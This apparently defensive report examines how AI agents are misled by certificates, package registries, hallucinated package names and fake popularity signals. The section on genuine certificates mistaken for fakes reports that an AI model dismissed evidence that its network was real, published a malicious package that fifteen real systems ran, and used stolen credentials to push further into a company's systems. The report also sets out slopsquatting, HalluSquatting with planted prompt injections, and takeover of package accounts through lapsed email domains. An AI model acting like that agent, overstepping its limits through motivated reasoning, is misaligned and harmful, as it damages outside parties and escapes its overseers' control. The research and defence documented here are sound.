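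Hertz told an interviewer that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them do too. Schneier, a security expert, predicts that attackers will exploit this trust. At least one person already had a package under a name connected with Clerk, which provides sign-in services.

Clerk's instructions used npx, a tool that runs a command from a JavaScript package. If the package is already on the machine, npx uses that copy. Otherwise, it treats the command as a package name and fetches the package from npm. Clerk's command came from a genuine package with a different name, and nobody had registered a package under the command's name. Someone outside Clerk then registered that name and added code that sent information about the user's machine to an outside server. On a machine without the genuine package, the official command would have fetched that person's package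 instead.

The instructions would have passed every check described earlier in this report, because Clerk had written them and published them on its real domain, behind a valid certificate. Checking that the package existed would have made matters worse by giving false reassurance, since the name became dangerous only when someone registered it. It is unclear from the reports how many machines ran the malicious package, or whether its author meant to target agents.

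Clerk corrected its instructions to name the genuine package explicitly. Publishers can prevent most such cases with little effort by registering the names of their own commands and regularly checking that they own every package and domain in their documentation. TechRadar also suggests that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute, but doubts that this will happen soon. An agent asked to install a vendor's software does need to follow the vendor's directions, but it could check that the vendor published the package before running anything.

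### Package accounts and lapsed email domains

A stranger can also take over a package that has an owner if the owner's email address is on an expired domain. Whoever registers the domain can receive mail at that address, reset the owner's password on the package registry and log in as the maintainer. They can then publish new versions under the established name, and the package keeps its history and existing users.

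In May 2022, an attacker took over ctx, a small Python package, by registering its maintainer's expired email domain and resetting the maintainer's PyPI password. The attacker then published versions that stole settings and credentials from the machines that ran them. The package had gone years without an update, and anyone who judged it by its age would have seen a long, clean record.

Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, estimated how many npm packages were open to the same attack. Among 1.63 million packages, they found 2,818 maintainer email addresses on expired domains. Those maintainers controlled 8,494 packages, about 0.5% of the total. The researchers did not take over any of the accounts, and stricter login rules since then have probably made many of them harder to steal.

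A survey summarized in the security newsletter tl;dr sec lists account takeover through expired email domains as a recurring flaw across package managers and registries.

PyPI introduced a countermeasure in 2025, which it describes in *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks*. PyPI monitors the domains in its users' email addresses. When a domain enters the 30-day redemption period, before a stranger can register it, PyPI stops treating addresses at that domain as verified and won't send password resets to them. It did this for more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025.

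The check only catches domains that pass through that stage, so PyPI would probably miss one that is sold privately or that a registrar auctions before deletion. Two-factor login, which PyPI has required for all accounts since January 2024, covers some of this gap because a password reset alone doesn't bypass it. But accounts inactive since before then may never have set it up, and these often belong to the maintainers of old packages who are most likely to have let a domain lapse. PyPI advises users whose only verified address is on their own domain to add a second one from a major email provider.

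## What a certificate authority vouches for

Someone who takes over a lapsed domain can usually get a valid certificate for it within minutes, because the most common kind of certificate only confirms control of the domain name. An agent that follows an old link to the site will connect without a warning. Certificate authorities have sometimes failed to verify even that control. In one recent case, by contrast, an AI model mistook genuine certificates for a sign that the internet around it was fake.

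### From request to connection

Suppose the operator of *docs.example* wants a certificate. Software on the server creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays on the server, and a request containing the public key and the domain name goes to a certificate authority.

The authority must then confirm that the applicant controls the domain, usually by setting one of the challenges described earlier, such as placing a file on the site. The CA/Browser Forum also requires the authority to check the domain's CAA records, where the holder can list the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. An authority missing from the list must refuse the request. If the holder has published no list, any authority may issue a certificate.

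If the checks succeed, the authority signs a statement that ties the public key to the domain name between two dates. It signs with its own private key, so anyone who has the authority's public key can confirm that nobody has altered the statement.

The authority normally also submits the certificate to public logs. As Cloudflare explains in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), several independent organizations run these logs, and many browsers reject a certificate without signed proof that at least two logs have received it. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

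The agent's browser makes the last checks when it connects to the server. The server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. The browser confirms that the certificate covers the domain in the address and hasn't expired. It then traces the signature back to an authority in its root store, the list of authorities it trusts.

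Browser and operating system makers choose which certificate authorities to trust, and their choices differ, so an agent's browser and its command-line tools may trust different authorities. Any trusted authority can normally issue certificates for any domain, so one careless authority can endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

The agent's browser or download tool checks the certificate and returns either a page or an error. The language model that directs the agent usually takes no part in the check.

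### Valid certificates on phishing sites

A domain-validated certificate proves that its applicant controlled the domain when the authority checked. The encrypted connection it enables stops anyone along the route from reading or changing what the agent and the server send each other, so an agent has good reason not to send a password to a site without a certificate.

A phisher who registers a lookalike name controls that name, and so passes the certificate authority's check. Other phishers don't need to apply for a certificate, because a fake login page on a free hosting service uses the host's certificate and one on a hacked site uses that site's. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require authorities to make extra checks on requests they consider high-risk, but those checks are meant to ensure that the request has been properly verified, so a phisher who controls the domain can still pass them.

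Anderson reports in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* that the security company PhishLabs found HTTPS certificates on only about 5% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016, and on 49% two years later. In a report on data from October 2025 to March 2026, Zscaler's security chief told SecurityBrief UK that 95% of phishing was hidden in encrypted traffic.

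Zscaler's figure is a share of the phishing in the traffic it monitors, while PhishLabs counted sites, so the two don't form a single series. Zscaler also sells tools for inspecting encrypted traffic, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Still, the direction is clear enough. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* that the spread of certificates has unintentionally helped malicious sites look trustworthy.

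If 99% of honest sites (an assumed figure) and 95% of phishing sites use HTTPS, an honest site is only about 1.04 times as likely to use it as a phishing site, and seeing HTTPS lowers a 1% risk of phishing only to 0.96%. If half of honest sites used it in 2016, when 5% of phishing sites did, an honest site was 10 times as likely to use it, and seeing HTTPS lowered the same risk to about 0.1%. Much of the advice to look for a padlock dates from around that time, and models have presumably learned it from the web.

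### The .mobi lookup

Some certificate authorities used to verify control of a domain by email instead of a challenge that the applicant's server answers. They looked up the domain's registered contact in WHOIS, a decades-old system of public registration records, and emailed that person a link. Clicking the link counted as proof of control. The method was reliable only if the WHOIS server supplied the right address.

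By 2024, the operator of the .mobi ending had long since moved its WHOIS server to a new address, and the old server's domain had expired. *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) describes how researchers at the security company watchTowr Labs bought that domain and set up a server there to see whether anyone still used it. Within five days, more than 135,000 systems had sent it about 2.5 million queries.

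Some of the queries came from certificate authorities. One of them, GlobalSign, accepted the researchers' email address as the contact for a .mobi domain owned by Microsoft. This showed that the lookup could fail, but the researchers stopped there and did not obtain a certificate.

This was another case of residual trust, but here a certificate authority kept trusting an abandoned name. GlobalSign had not kept its own list of WHOIS servers up to date, according to the incident report by Bonjean (2024), in *GlobalSign*. The company found no wrongly issued .mobi certificates, but it found 264 certificates, across 14 domain endings, whose domain checks it could no longer rely on. It revoked them all by September 13, four days after it learned of the problem. There is no sign that impostors had obtained any of them.

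GlobalSign heard about the flaw from an Ars Technica journalist who wanted a comment before the research came out. It blocked new .mobi certificates about five hours later. Bonjean considers the warning lucky, because without it an attacker might have used the published research to exploit the flaw before GlobalSign could respond. The company concluded that even the official list of WHOIS servers was unreliable, since nobody can make the operators of domain endings keep their entries current. Updating its own copy would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

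The CA/Browser Forum responded by phasing out the method in *Ballot SC080v3* (2024). From January 15, 2025, certificate authorities could not use WHOIS server information more than 48 hours old. From July 15, they could no longer issue certificates by contacting the person listed in WHOIS or reuse earlier approvals obtained that way. No member voted against the change, and the Forum had seen little evidence that many customers still needed the old method.

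The Forum had already approved checks from several network locations to address a different weakness. An attacker who hijacks internet routes can divert an authority's challenge to their own server and pass it. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), attackers had obtained certificates this way and used them to impersonate websites.

The CA/Browser Forum has made these checks mandatory in stages. Since September 15, 2025, an authority has had to refuse a request if too many of its remote locations disagree with the first result. The minimum rose from two remote locations to three in March 2026 and to four in June, and it becomes five on December 15. The remote locations must be at least 500 kilometers apart, and an authority that uses five or fewer may ignore one that disagrees.

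Querying from more locations would not have prevented the .mobi failure, because the researchers owned the old server's domain and a query from anywhere would have reached them.

### Certificates that Cloudflare never requested

Millions of devices use 1.1.1.1, a free service from Cloudflare that turns domain names into network addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina attributed them to internal testing and an error in entering the address. An impostor with such a certificate might have been able to see which sites a device looked up and change the answers.

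To do that, an attacker would also have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not, so some programs would have accepted the certificate and others would have rejected it. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse, though it says it would not be able to see some kinds of interception. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

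In 2011, an intruder used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of certificates. The industry responded to cases like this by developing public logs of certificates. A log can't stop an authority from issuing a wrong certificate, but it lets other people find out afterwards if they look.

Nobody publicly reported Fina's certificates until September 2025, about 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare sells certificate monitoring to customers, but its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to network addresses. Cloudflare also misjudged two private reports before its staff noticed a message on a public mailing list. That message, Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), identified three certificates that were still valid. Fina revoked those three the next day. It had already revoked the other nine, some within minutes of issuing them.

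Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because Fina had chosen to log the certificates. Most software that looks up domain names doesn't require proof of logging, so it would have accepted unlogged certificates too. Many command-line download tools don't require proof either, so an agent that fetches files through a shell instead of a browser may also accept an unlogged certificate.

Requiring proof that a certificate was logged would make wrongly issued certificates easier to discover, but an agent can't treat a log entry as approval. The logs also contain phishing sites' certificates, and usually only a domain's owner can tell which of its certificates someone else requested.

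### Certificates that outlast ownership

A certificate can also become misleading even if the authority made no mistake. When a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still have a valid certificate and its private key. If they can divert the domain's traffic, they can impersonate the new owner until the certificate expires. This reverses the takeovers in the previous section, where the new owner exploits trust that the old one earned.

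Revocation is supposed to deal with this, but someone has to notice the change and report it, the authority has to cancel the certificate, and each visitor's software has to receive notice of the cancellation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that the services that distribute this information are too slow and unreliable to protect people. Software enforces expiry dates much more consistently, so in April 2025 the Forum agreed to shorten certificates' lifetimes in stages. Twenty-five authorities and all four participating browser makers voted in favor, five authorities abstained, and no one voted against.

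| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Oldest domain check an authority may reuse | Longest gap between check and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, because an authority may rely on an earlier check when it issues a new certificate. A certificate issued today lasts at most 200 days, but by the time it expires, the proof of control behind it can be more than a year old.

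The shorter limits matter most for domains that change hands quickly. If a domain was last checked on the day its registration expired and a stranger registered it five weeks later, the former holder could still have a valid certificate for about a year under the present rules, or about three weeks under the 2029 rules. A private sale or an auction skips the five-week wait, so the former holder's certificate could remain valid for five weeks longer after the buyer takes over.

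TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, accepted that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but called the final cut from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". It said in its statement (in Helme, *shorter certificates are coming*) that nobody could show users how dangerous a 100-day certificate was, whereas the harm from phishing was plain. It also feared that some sites would fail to automate their renewals and go back to unencrypted connections.

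The ballot cites research on how former owners and other outsiders can keep valid certificates, but it doesn't estimate how often such certificates have been abused. TWCA's comparison with phishing is also fair. Someone who buys a lapsed domain to exploit its reputation can get a new, accurate certificate, however short certificate lifetimes are.

### Genuine certificates mistaken for fakes

The errors so far come from reading too much into a valid certificate. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious PyPI package described in the previous section, instead drew the wrong conclusion from several. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) explains how the model justified releasing the package.

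In a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was told that its environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Early in the run, the model reasoned that on the real internet, publishing the package would be an actual attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

The agent then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, on the grounds that it didn't recognize the certificate authorities securing its connections. The authorities were genuine. It also took the machines' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

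Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour it was online. Claude obtained credentials from the security company's scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

An unfamiliar certificate authority is some evidence of a simulation, because people who build test networks often create their own. But companies also create their own on real networks to inspect employees' traffic, and established authorities begin issuing under new names after a model's training ends. An unfamiliar name would be strong evidence only if the model recognized nearly every genuine authority, and it didn't. Checking the names against a published root store would have been a better test than relying on memory, although a careful simulation could imitate genuine certificates too.

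Anthropic initially saw the three incidents in its review as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models something false about their surroundings, and they acted on it. It added that how far Claude went to publish the package fell short of ideal behavior, whatever the model believed.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more of the blame on the models. Preliminary findings from its ongoing investigation pointed to recklessness and motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. Anthropic still held that the design of the tests had contributed. The inference about certificates fits motivated reasoning, since Mythos 5 identified what would make its plan wrong and then found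 a reason to dismiss that possibility. But this was a single run, and a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its decision.

Anthropic has since asked outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of stating that the internet is unavailable. Such an instruction applies whether or not the model classifies the network as real, so a mistake about certificates would no longer determine which actions the model treats as allowed.

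### Certified identities for agents and tool servers

Agents also connect to other agents and to tool servers, programs that offer functions such as searching a database. Several projects aim to give these parties identities that others can check. The proposed Agent Name Service is a directory that would give each agent a name and a certificate, like a website's. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets operators sign the "card" that describes what their agent can do. Publishers must prove that they control a domain before they can use a name based on it in the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

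Such identities would make it harder for a stranger to pose as a known agent or tool server, and would help people trace an action to whoever operates the agent. After the Anthropic incidents, Charlie Eriksen, the Aikido researcher who studied unclaimed npm names, asked who is ultimately responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). A certificate could identify the operator, but a court or a contract would still have to settle who was liable.

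A fraudster could get an agent identity based on domain control for a lookalike name, or hundreds of them for hundreds of names. Checking the legal entity behind an agent would make false identities more expensive. But the web's strictest certificates already require this check for sites, and they don't guarantee that the holder is honest. According to the CA/Browser Forum, they don't even guarantee that the holder is actively in business or obeys the law.

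Certificates for AI agents would leave further gaps, because a key can stay the same while the system behind it changes. Without getting a new certificate, an operator could replace the model or rewrite its instructions, and a tool server could start returning different results. Binding the certificate to a particular version of the software would narrow these gaps, but the same model can still behave differently depending on what it reads.

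A prompt-injected agent would still sign its messages with the same valid key. The recipient could confirm which agent sent a request, but not whether the agent's user wanted it or had the right to make it. A tool server that deletes files would need to check permissions separately.

In the PyPI incident, a certificate naming Anthropic as the operator of Claude Mythos 5 would have been accurate. It might have helped the security company work out who had broken in, but the package would have done the same damage.

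## Lookalike and invented package names

A listing in a package registry shows only that some account published files under a name that was free at the time. This is weaker evidence than a certificate, which at least shows that its applicant controlled a domain. Agents install software by name and often supply the name from memory, so an attacker can register a name that resembles a real package's or one that language models tend to make up.

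### From a name to running code

To install a package, an agent gives the package's name to a package manager, such as pip for Python or npm's command-line tool for JavaScript. The package manager looks up that exact name in the registry and gets back a list of versions. Unless the command or the project's files specify a version, it normally downloads the newest compatible one. It also downloads the packages that this one requires, and any that those require in turn, so one command can install dozens of packages that the agent never chose.

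A package's code can run during installation or later, when a program loads it. npm now runs dependencies' setup scripts only with approval, but pip sometimes has to run a package's build instructions to install it.

The package manager installs whatever package is registered under the name it is given, without checking whether it is the one the user wanted. The command fails if nobody has registered the name.

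A Python library can have one name in the registry and another in the code that imports it, which makes wrong names more likely. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, had to build a mapping between the two before they could check whether a model's package names were real. An agent that sees a missing-module error has to work out which package supplies the module, and installing a package under the module's name may fetch the wrong one.

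*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The registries remove malicious packages once they learn of them, but until then those packages are listed just as honest ones are. Every package that an agent can install from a registry has a listing, so among these packages a listing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the agent's estimate of the risk.

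### Typing errors and model errors

Typosquatting works much the same way with packages as with domains. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* gives an early npm example from 2017, when an attacker published *crossenv* to catch people who wanted the popular *cross-env*. npm now rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones.

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models tend to invent. Security researcher Bar Lanyado documented the problem in 2023, but the word dates from April 2025. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the term in a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests, which could reveal the missing packages that developers were trying to install.

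Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented package names came up repeatedly. One was *huggingface-cli*, a plausible but wrong name for a real tool. He published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Durnas adds that Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. People following those instructions could have installed the package without using a model.

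A typosquatter can work out likely typing mistakes from a popular name and a keyboard layout, but a slopsquatter has to query models to find out which nonexistent package names they generate. This requires no contact with the victim. In Churilov's pipeline, about 200,000 model responses cost roughly $1,160.

### The 2024 baseline

The most widely cited measurement of invented package names is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions. Half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models answered in Python and 14 also answered in JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples.

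The researchers collected package names from these samples in three ways. They looked for install commands, which appeared in only about 7% of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then asked which packages the original question called for. They counted any name missing from the registries' lists of January 10, 2024 as invented.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, counting repeats, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) didn't exist. Without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The rate of invented names, counting repeats, was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models.

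These percentages are shares of package names, not of code samples, and one code sample can produce several names or none. The security company Socket confuses the two when it reports that the worst models hallucinated "in over a third of outputs". Most of the names also came from follow-up questions, so the paper doesn't show how often a user who simply ran the code would have tried to install a nonexistent package.

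To see whether invented package names were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. The test covered only four models and only Python. The 43% applies to prompts that had already produced an invented name, not to programming questions in general.

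Most of the invented names didn't look like typing errors. Only 13.4% of the distinct Python names were within two character changes of a real package, and nearly half were at least six changes away, so a registry rule against similar names would miss most of them. Durnas presents roughly the same figures as a breakdown into typos, blends of real names and pure fabrications, but the researchers counted only how many characters differed, and we can't tell from that how a model arrived at a name. They did find that 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

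### Five newer models

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 responses. After rechecking the package names against the live registries in November, Churilov reported that 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions were invented and that all five models shared 104 of the invented names. Early versions of the paper had reported 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names.

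The largest correction came from Python libraries whose module name differs from their package name. The earlier analysis had counted some correct code as wrong because the code used a real library's module name. Some other names belonged to packages newer than the lists used for checking, and nobody could have registered others because they broke the registries' naming rules.

The way a study counts invented packages can change its result considerably. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% if the study had counted Python's standard library modules, which need no installation, as missing packages.

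| Figure | Source | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% and 21.7% | Spracklen and colleagues | Package names given by commercial and open models, respectively |
| 43% | Spracklen and colleagues | Invented names that came back in all ten reruns of a prompt that had produced them |
| 3.63% to 5.02% | Churilov | Package mentions, depending on the model |
| 2.15% to 3.39% | Churilov | Responses containing at least one invented name, depending on the model |

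Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as accurate as the best commercial ones of 2024, and that open models have caught up. The second conclusion is based only on DeepSeek, and small open models run locally may still do much worse. The comparison across years is also rough, because Churilov took package names from install commands and the code itself, while Spracklen and colleagues considered the code an unreliable source and questioned the models instead.

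The models answered without search or other tools, so the rates don't describe a modern coding agent at work. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting and gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. It had the highest rate of invented names per package mention but the lowest per response, because an empty response contains no packages.

### Why shared errors matter more than the average

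A slopsquatter benefits only when a model gives the exact name they registered. Suppose one model invents 5% of the package names it gives but never repeats an invented name, while another invents only 1% but always gives the same one. In 100,000 mentions, the first model makes 5,000 errors and the second makes 1,000. An attacker who registers one name can exploit at most one of the first model's errors, but all 1,000 of the second's.

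An invented name that several models share is even more useful to an attacker, who then doesn't need to know which model a victim uses. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models they tested. That figure may understate the problem of shared names, because it gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared a hundred times.

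In Churilov's counts, the 104 shared names were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but made up 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. On average, each shared name appeared 26 times and each of the others fewer than twice. Part of that gap is automatic, since a name can't be on the shared list without appearing at least five times. How many people would see a name also depends on how often people ask the questions that produce it, which neither study measured.

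Just over half of the shared names (54) were one character away from a registered package. So slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap more among the names an attacker would want most than among invented names in general.

An attacker also has to be able to register the name. After Churilov disclosed the original list, PyPI's security team reported that its rules left 41 of the Python names available to register, and Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the JavaScript names. All 12 JavaScript names are still on the corrected list, but PyPI didn't say which 41 names it meant, so the number of available Python names on that list is unknown.

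Concentration also helps defenders, because a registry could review a list of about a hundred names, whereas reserving all 205,474 in advance would get in the way of honest developers. The list would need regular updates, because new models may generate different invented names. PyPI already keeps a list of prohibited names.

### Who registers invented names

The full shared list went into a public repository by mistake on April 30, 2026, a day after the private disclosure, and stayed there until November 7. This let Churilov check whether publishing the names would attract attackers. By the time the list was removed, someone had registered one of the 104 exposed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group.

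The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and few people may have seen the list. But most of the invented names stayed unregistered for six months. Of the 25 that were registered, at least one had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The one exposed name led to an empty package.

Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. Churilov relied on OSV, a public database of security problems. OpenSourceMalware reports that researchers seeking bug bounties were behind 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025, so the 23 names are not necessarily 23 cases of slopsquatting by criminals.

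It is hard to establish why an attacker chose a package's name, even when the package is plainly malicious. Durnas describes *unused-imports*, an npm package that contained malware and whose name was a shortened version of a real package's name. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and npm has since blocked it. Aikido, the company that published Durnas's article, suspects slopsquatting but says it can't prove why the attacker chose the name. A person could have shortened the real name as easily as a model.

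### From one batch of skills to 237 repositories

An invented package name can spread after the conversation with the model ends. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, *react-codeshift*, to an October 17, 2025 update to a public GitHub repository. The update added 47 AI-written agent skills, apparently without human review. At least two included instructions for agents to run *react-codeshift*, a package that didn't exist. Its name looks like a blend of *jscodeshift* and *react-codemod*, the names of two real tools for updating code.

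Other people then copied the skills. About 100 repositories were direct copies that kept the file in its original place, and one user added the file to more than 30 projects. One person translated it into Japanese, and another changed the command to use a different tool but kept the invented name. By January 14, 2026, the name was in 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name that day and published a harmless placeholder.

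All 237 trace back to the same update, so they reflect one error copied many times. An agent that searched GitHub to see whether anyone used the package would have found hundreds of apparent confirmations. This is the same problem of correlated sources described in the section on search results, except that nobody planned it here.

The placeholder had about 74 downloads on its first day and between one and four on each of the next five days. Eriksen says unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from automated scanners and copies of the registry, and none afterward, so he attributes the placeholder's later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download records don't show whether an agent or a person trying out the skill ran the command.

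The command used npx, which requires confirmation before fetching a package it doesn't have. Eriksen expects both agents and people to agree without thinking, because the confirmation prompt shows the package's name, which would match the instructions exactly.

### Wrong owners and wrong skills

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied similar mistakes outside the package registries. They describe adversarial HalluSquatting, in which an attacker registers the wrong address that agents tend to give for a popular project and puts a prompt injection there. The agent only has to read the attacker's text, which may then lead it to run something, whereas Churilov's attack requires a victim to install malicious code.

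The researchers first looked at GitHub repositories, whose addresses include the owner's name. Users often remember only the project's name, so the agent has to supply the owner. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for commands to download 15 projects, making 100 requests per project to each model and giving them no tools. The models got the address wrong 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2018 or earlier. For ten projects created in 2025 that were trending on GitHub during the study, the error rate was 92.4%, probably because most of them were too new to be in the models' training data.

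An attacker can register the account in a wrong address only if nobody already has it. In many cases the models gave a real account that had nothing to do with the project. In 27% of the requests for recent projects, the account didn't exist, so anyone could have claimed it. As with packages, errors that recur are more useful to an attacker. For 26 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, a single wrong address made up more than half of the answers.

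In tests of three models in Cursor's command-line agent, the address was right in 93.4% of runs where the agent searched the web first and wrong in 99.1% of runs where it didn't. The agent skipped the search about a third of the time, and small differences in the wording of the request affected whether it searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to copy a project, but in only 2% when asked to print the command for copying it.

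The researchers then registered a wrong address for another project and ran 20 trials of each attack on six coding assistants. The full attack, from the wrong address to the agent carrying out the planted instructions, succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials. The researchers had picked a project whose most common wrong address was unregistered, so these rates show what an attacker could achieve with a well-chosen target. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, are no longer current.

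Rates were higher for agent skills. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills by their displayed names, ten times each, it chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 attempts (91%). They had selected these skills because their names had features that confused assistants in earlier trials, so the result is not an estimate for all of the more than 56,000 skills in the marketplace. For one skill, OpenClaw sometimes searched the marketplace first and found the right identifier. But for three skills documented in Chinese, the marketplace's top ten results for an English request did not include the genuine skill.

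GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw replied that the report fell outside the scope of their security programs. GitHub said letting people register available names was expected behavior, and Anthropic pointed out that other companies had made the agents. But ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, said it was considering reserving risky names. It added that an attacker would still have to get past its malware scans, which the researchers hadn't tested because they published only harmless copies.

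### What an existence check catches

Before installing a package, almost any agent with a shell can look it up in a second, and the lookup reliably identifies names that nobody has registered.

A registry lookup flags invented names that nobody has registered, but those names are harmless at that moment because an attempt to install one fails. Of Churilov's 2,282 invented names, 2,257 were still unregistered in November 2026. A lookup would have flagged those and passed the other 25, including any that an attacker had claimed. The immediate danger is only in the names that pass. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this "the illusion of verification" and add that an attacker can also supply convincing documentation and a matching GitHub page.

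An agent that responds to a failed installation by guessing other package names until one installs can make things worse, because it will stop at the first name that somebody has registered.

The lookup is more useful when an agent is writing instructions for later use. If someone had checked react-codeshift in October 2025, the name would never have entered the skills, and others could not have copied it. After January 14, 2026, the same check would have found Eriksen's package, and the command would have passed. The unowned names in companies' documentation, described earlier, need the same early check.

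Methods that train models to stop inventing names have a similar weakness if they use the registry to decide which names are real. Churilov notes that if an attacker registers an invented name in advance, the training will count it as correct. Such registrations seem rare so far, at about 1% in six months.

*Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, compared AI code generation with and without live checks. Eleven models without tools wrote code for 100 web-development tasks. Most of their answers contained no invented packages, but tasks that combined several new libraries sometimes produced two to four. Park then ran the ten worst tasks by hand through coding agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, which had three extra tools, did best but still produced a few.

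The halving is probably an overestimate. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, and some of those bad results would have been due to chance, so even the same models might have done better on a second try. The agents also ran on different models from one another, which makes it hard to attribute the halving to the tools.

The study also did not test a plain registry lookup. Cursor's extra tools supplied current documentation, searched the web and helped break tasks into steps. One of its remaining errors was using JavaScript package names in Python, which a PyPI lookup would have caught if the name was unregistered there. The study suggests that current information reduces the number of invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found the same in a larger test, where retrieving relevant information cut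 the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Fewer invented names give attackers fewer chances, even if nobody checks the names afterward.

TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, a shorter account of Park's study, warns that simple lookups on PyPI give a false sense of security. Raj and Sahu's tool first checks whether a package exists. If it does, the tool passes ten facts about its name and registry record to a classifier, which judges whether the package looks suspicious. They tried the tool with coding models small enough to run on a user's own computer. The models invented names in 0% to 10% of routine requests, but in 40% to 73% of requests written to provoke invented names. Overall, 76% of runs produced code with no invented packages, but this is little evidence of how well the classifier would recognize a malicious package that already exists.

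To make that judgment, an agent needs to know who published the package and whether it is the one the user meant.

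## Popularity, publisher identity and provenance in registries

An agent judging an item in a registry can usually see how popular it is and which account published it. Some registries also scan uploads for malware, and some attach provenance attestations (signed build records). Popularity is the easiest of these signals to fake, and provenance is the hardest. Each has failed at least once, either in a real attack or only in a researcher's demonstration.

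### Stars and download counts

GitHub users can "star" a repository to show appreciation or find it again later. Many developers use star counts to choose software, although stars correlate only moderately with use. Merchants sell stars, often in batches of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of them starring each repository within 30 days.

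The search flagged 6.0 million stars. Fake accounts may also star well-known projects to look legitimate, so the researchers kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than half the stars in at least one month and more than 10% overall. That left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars.

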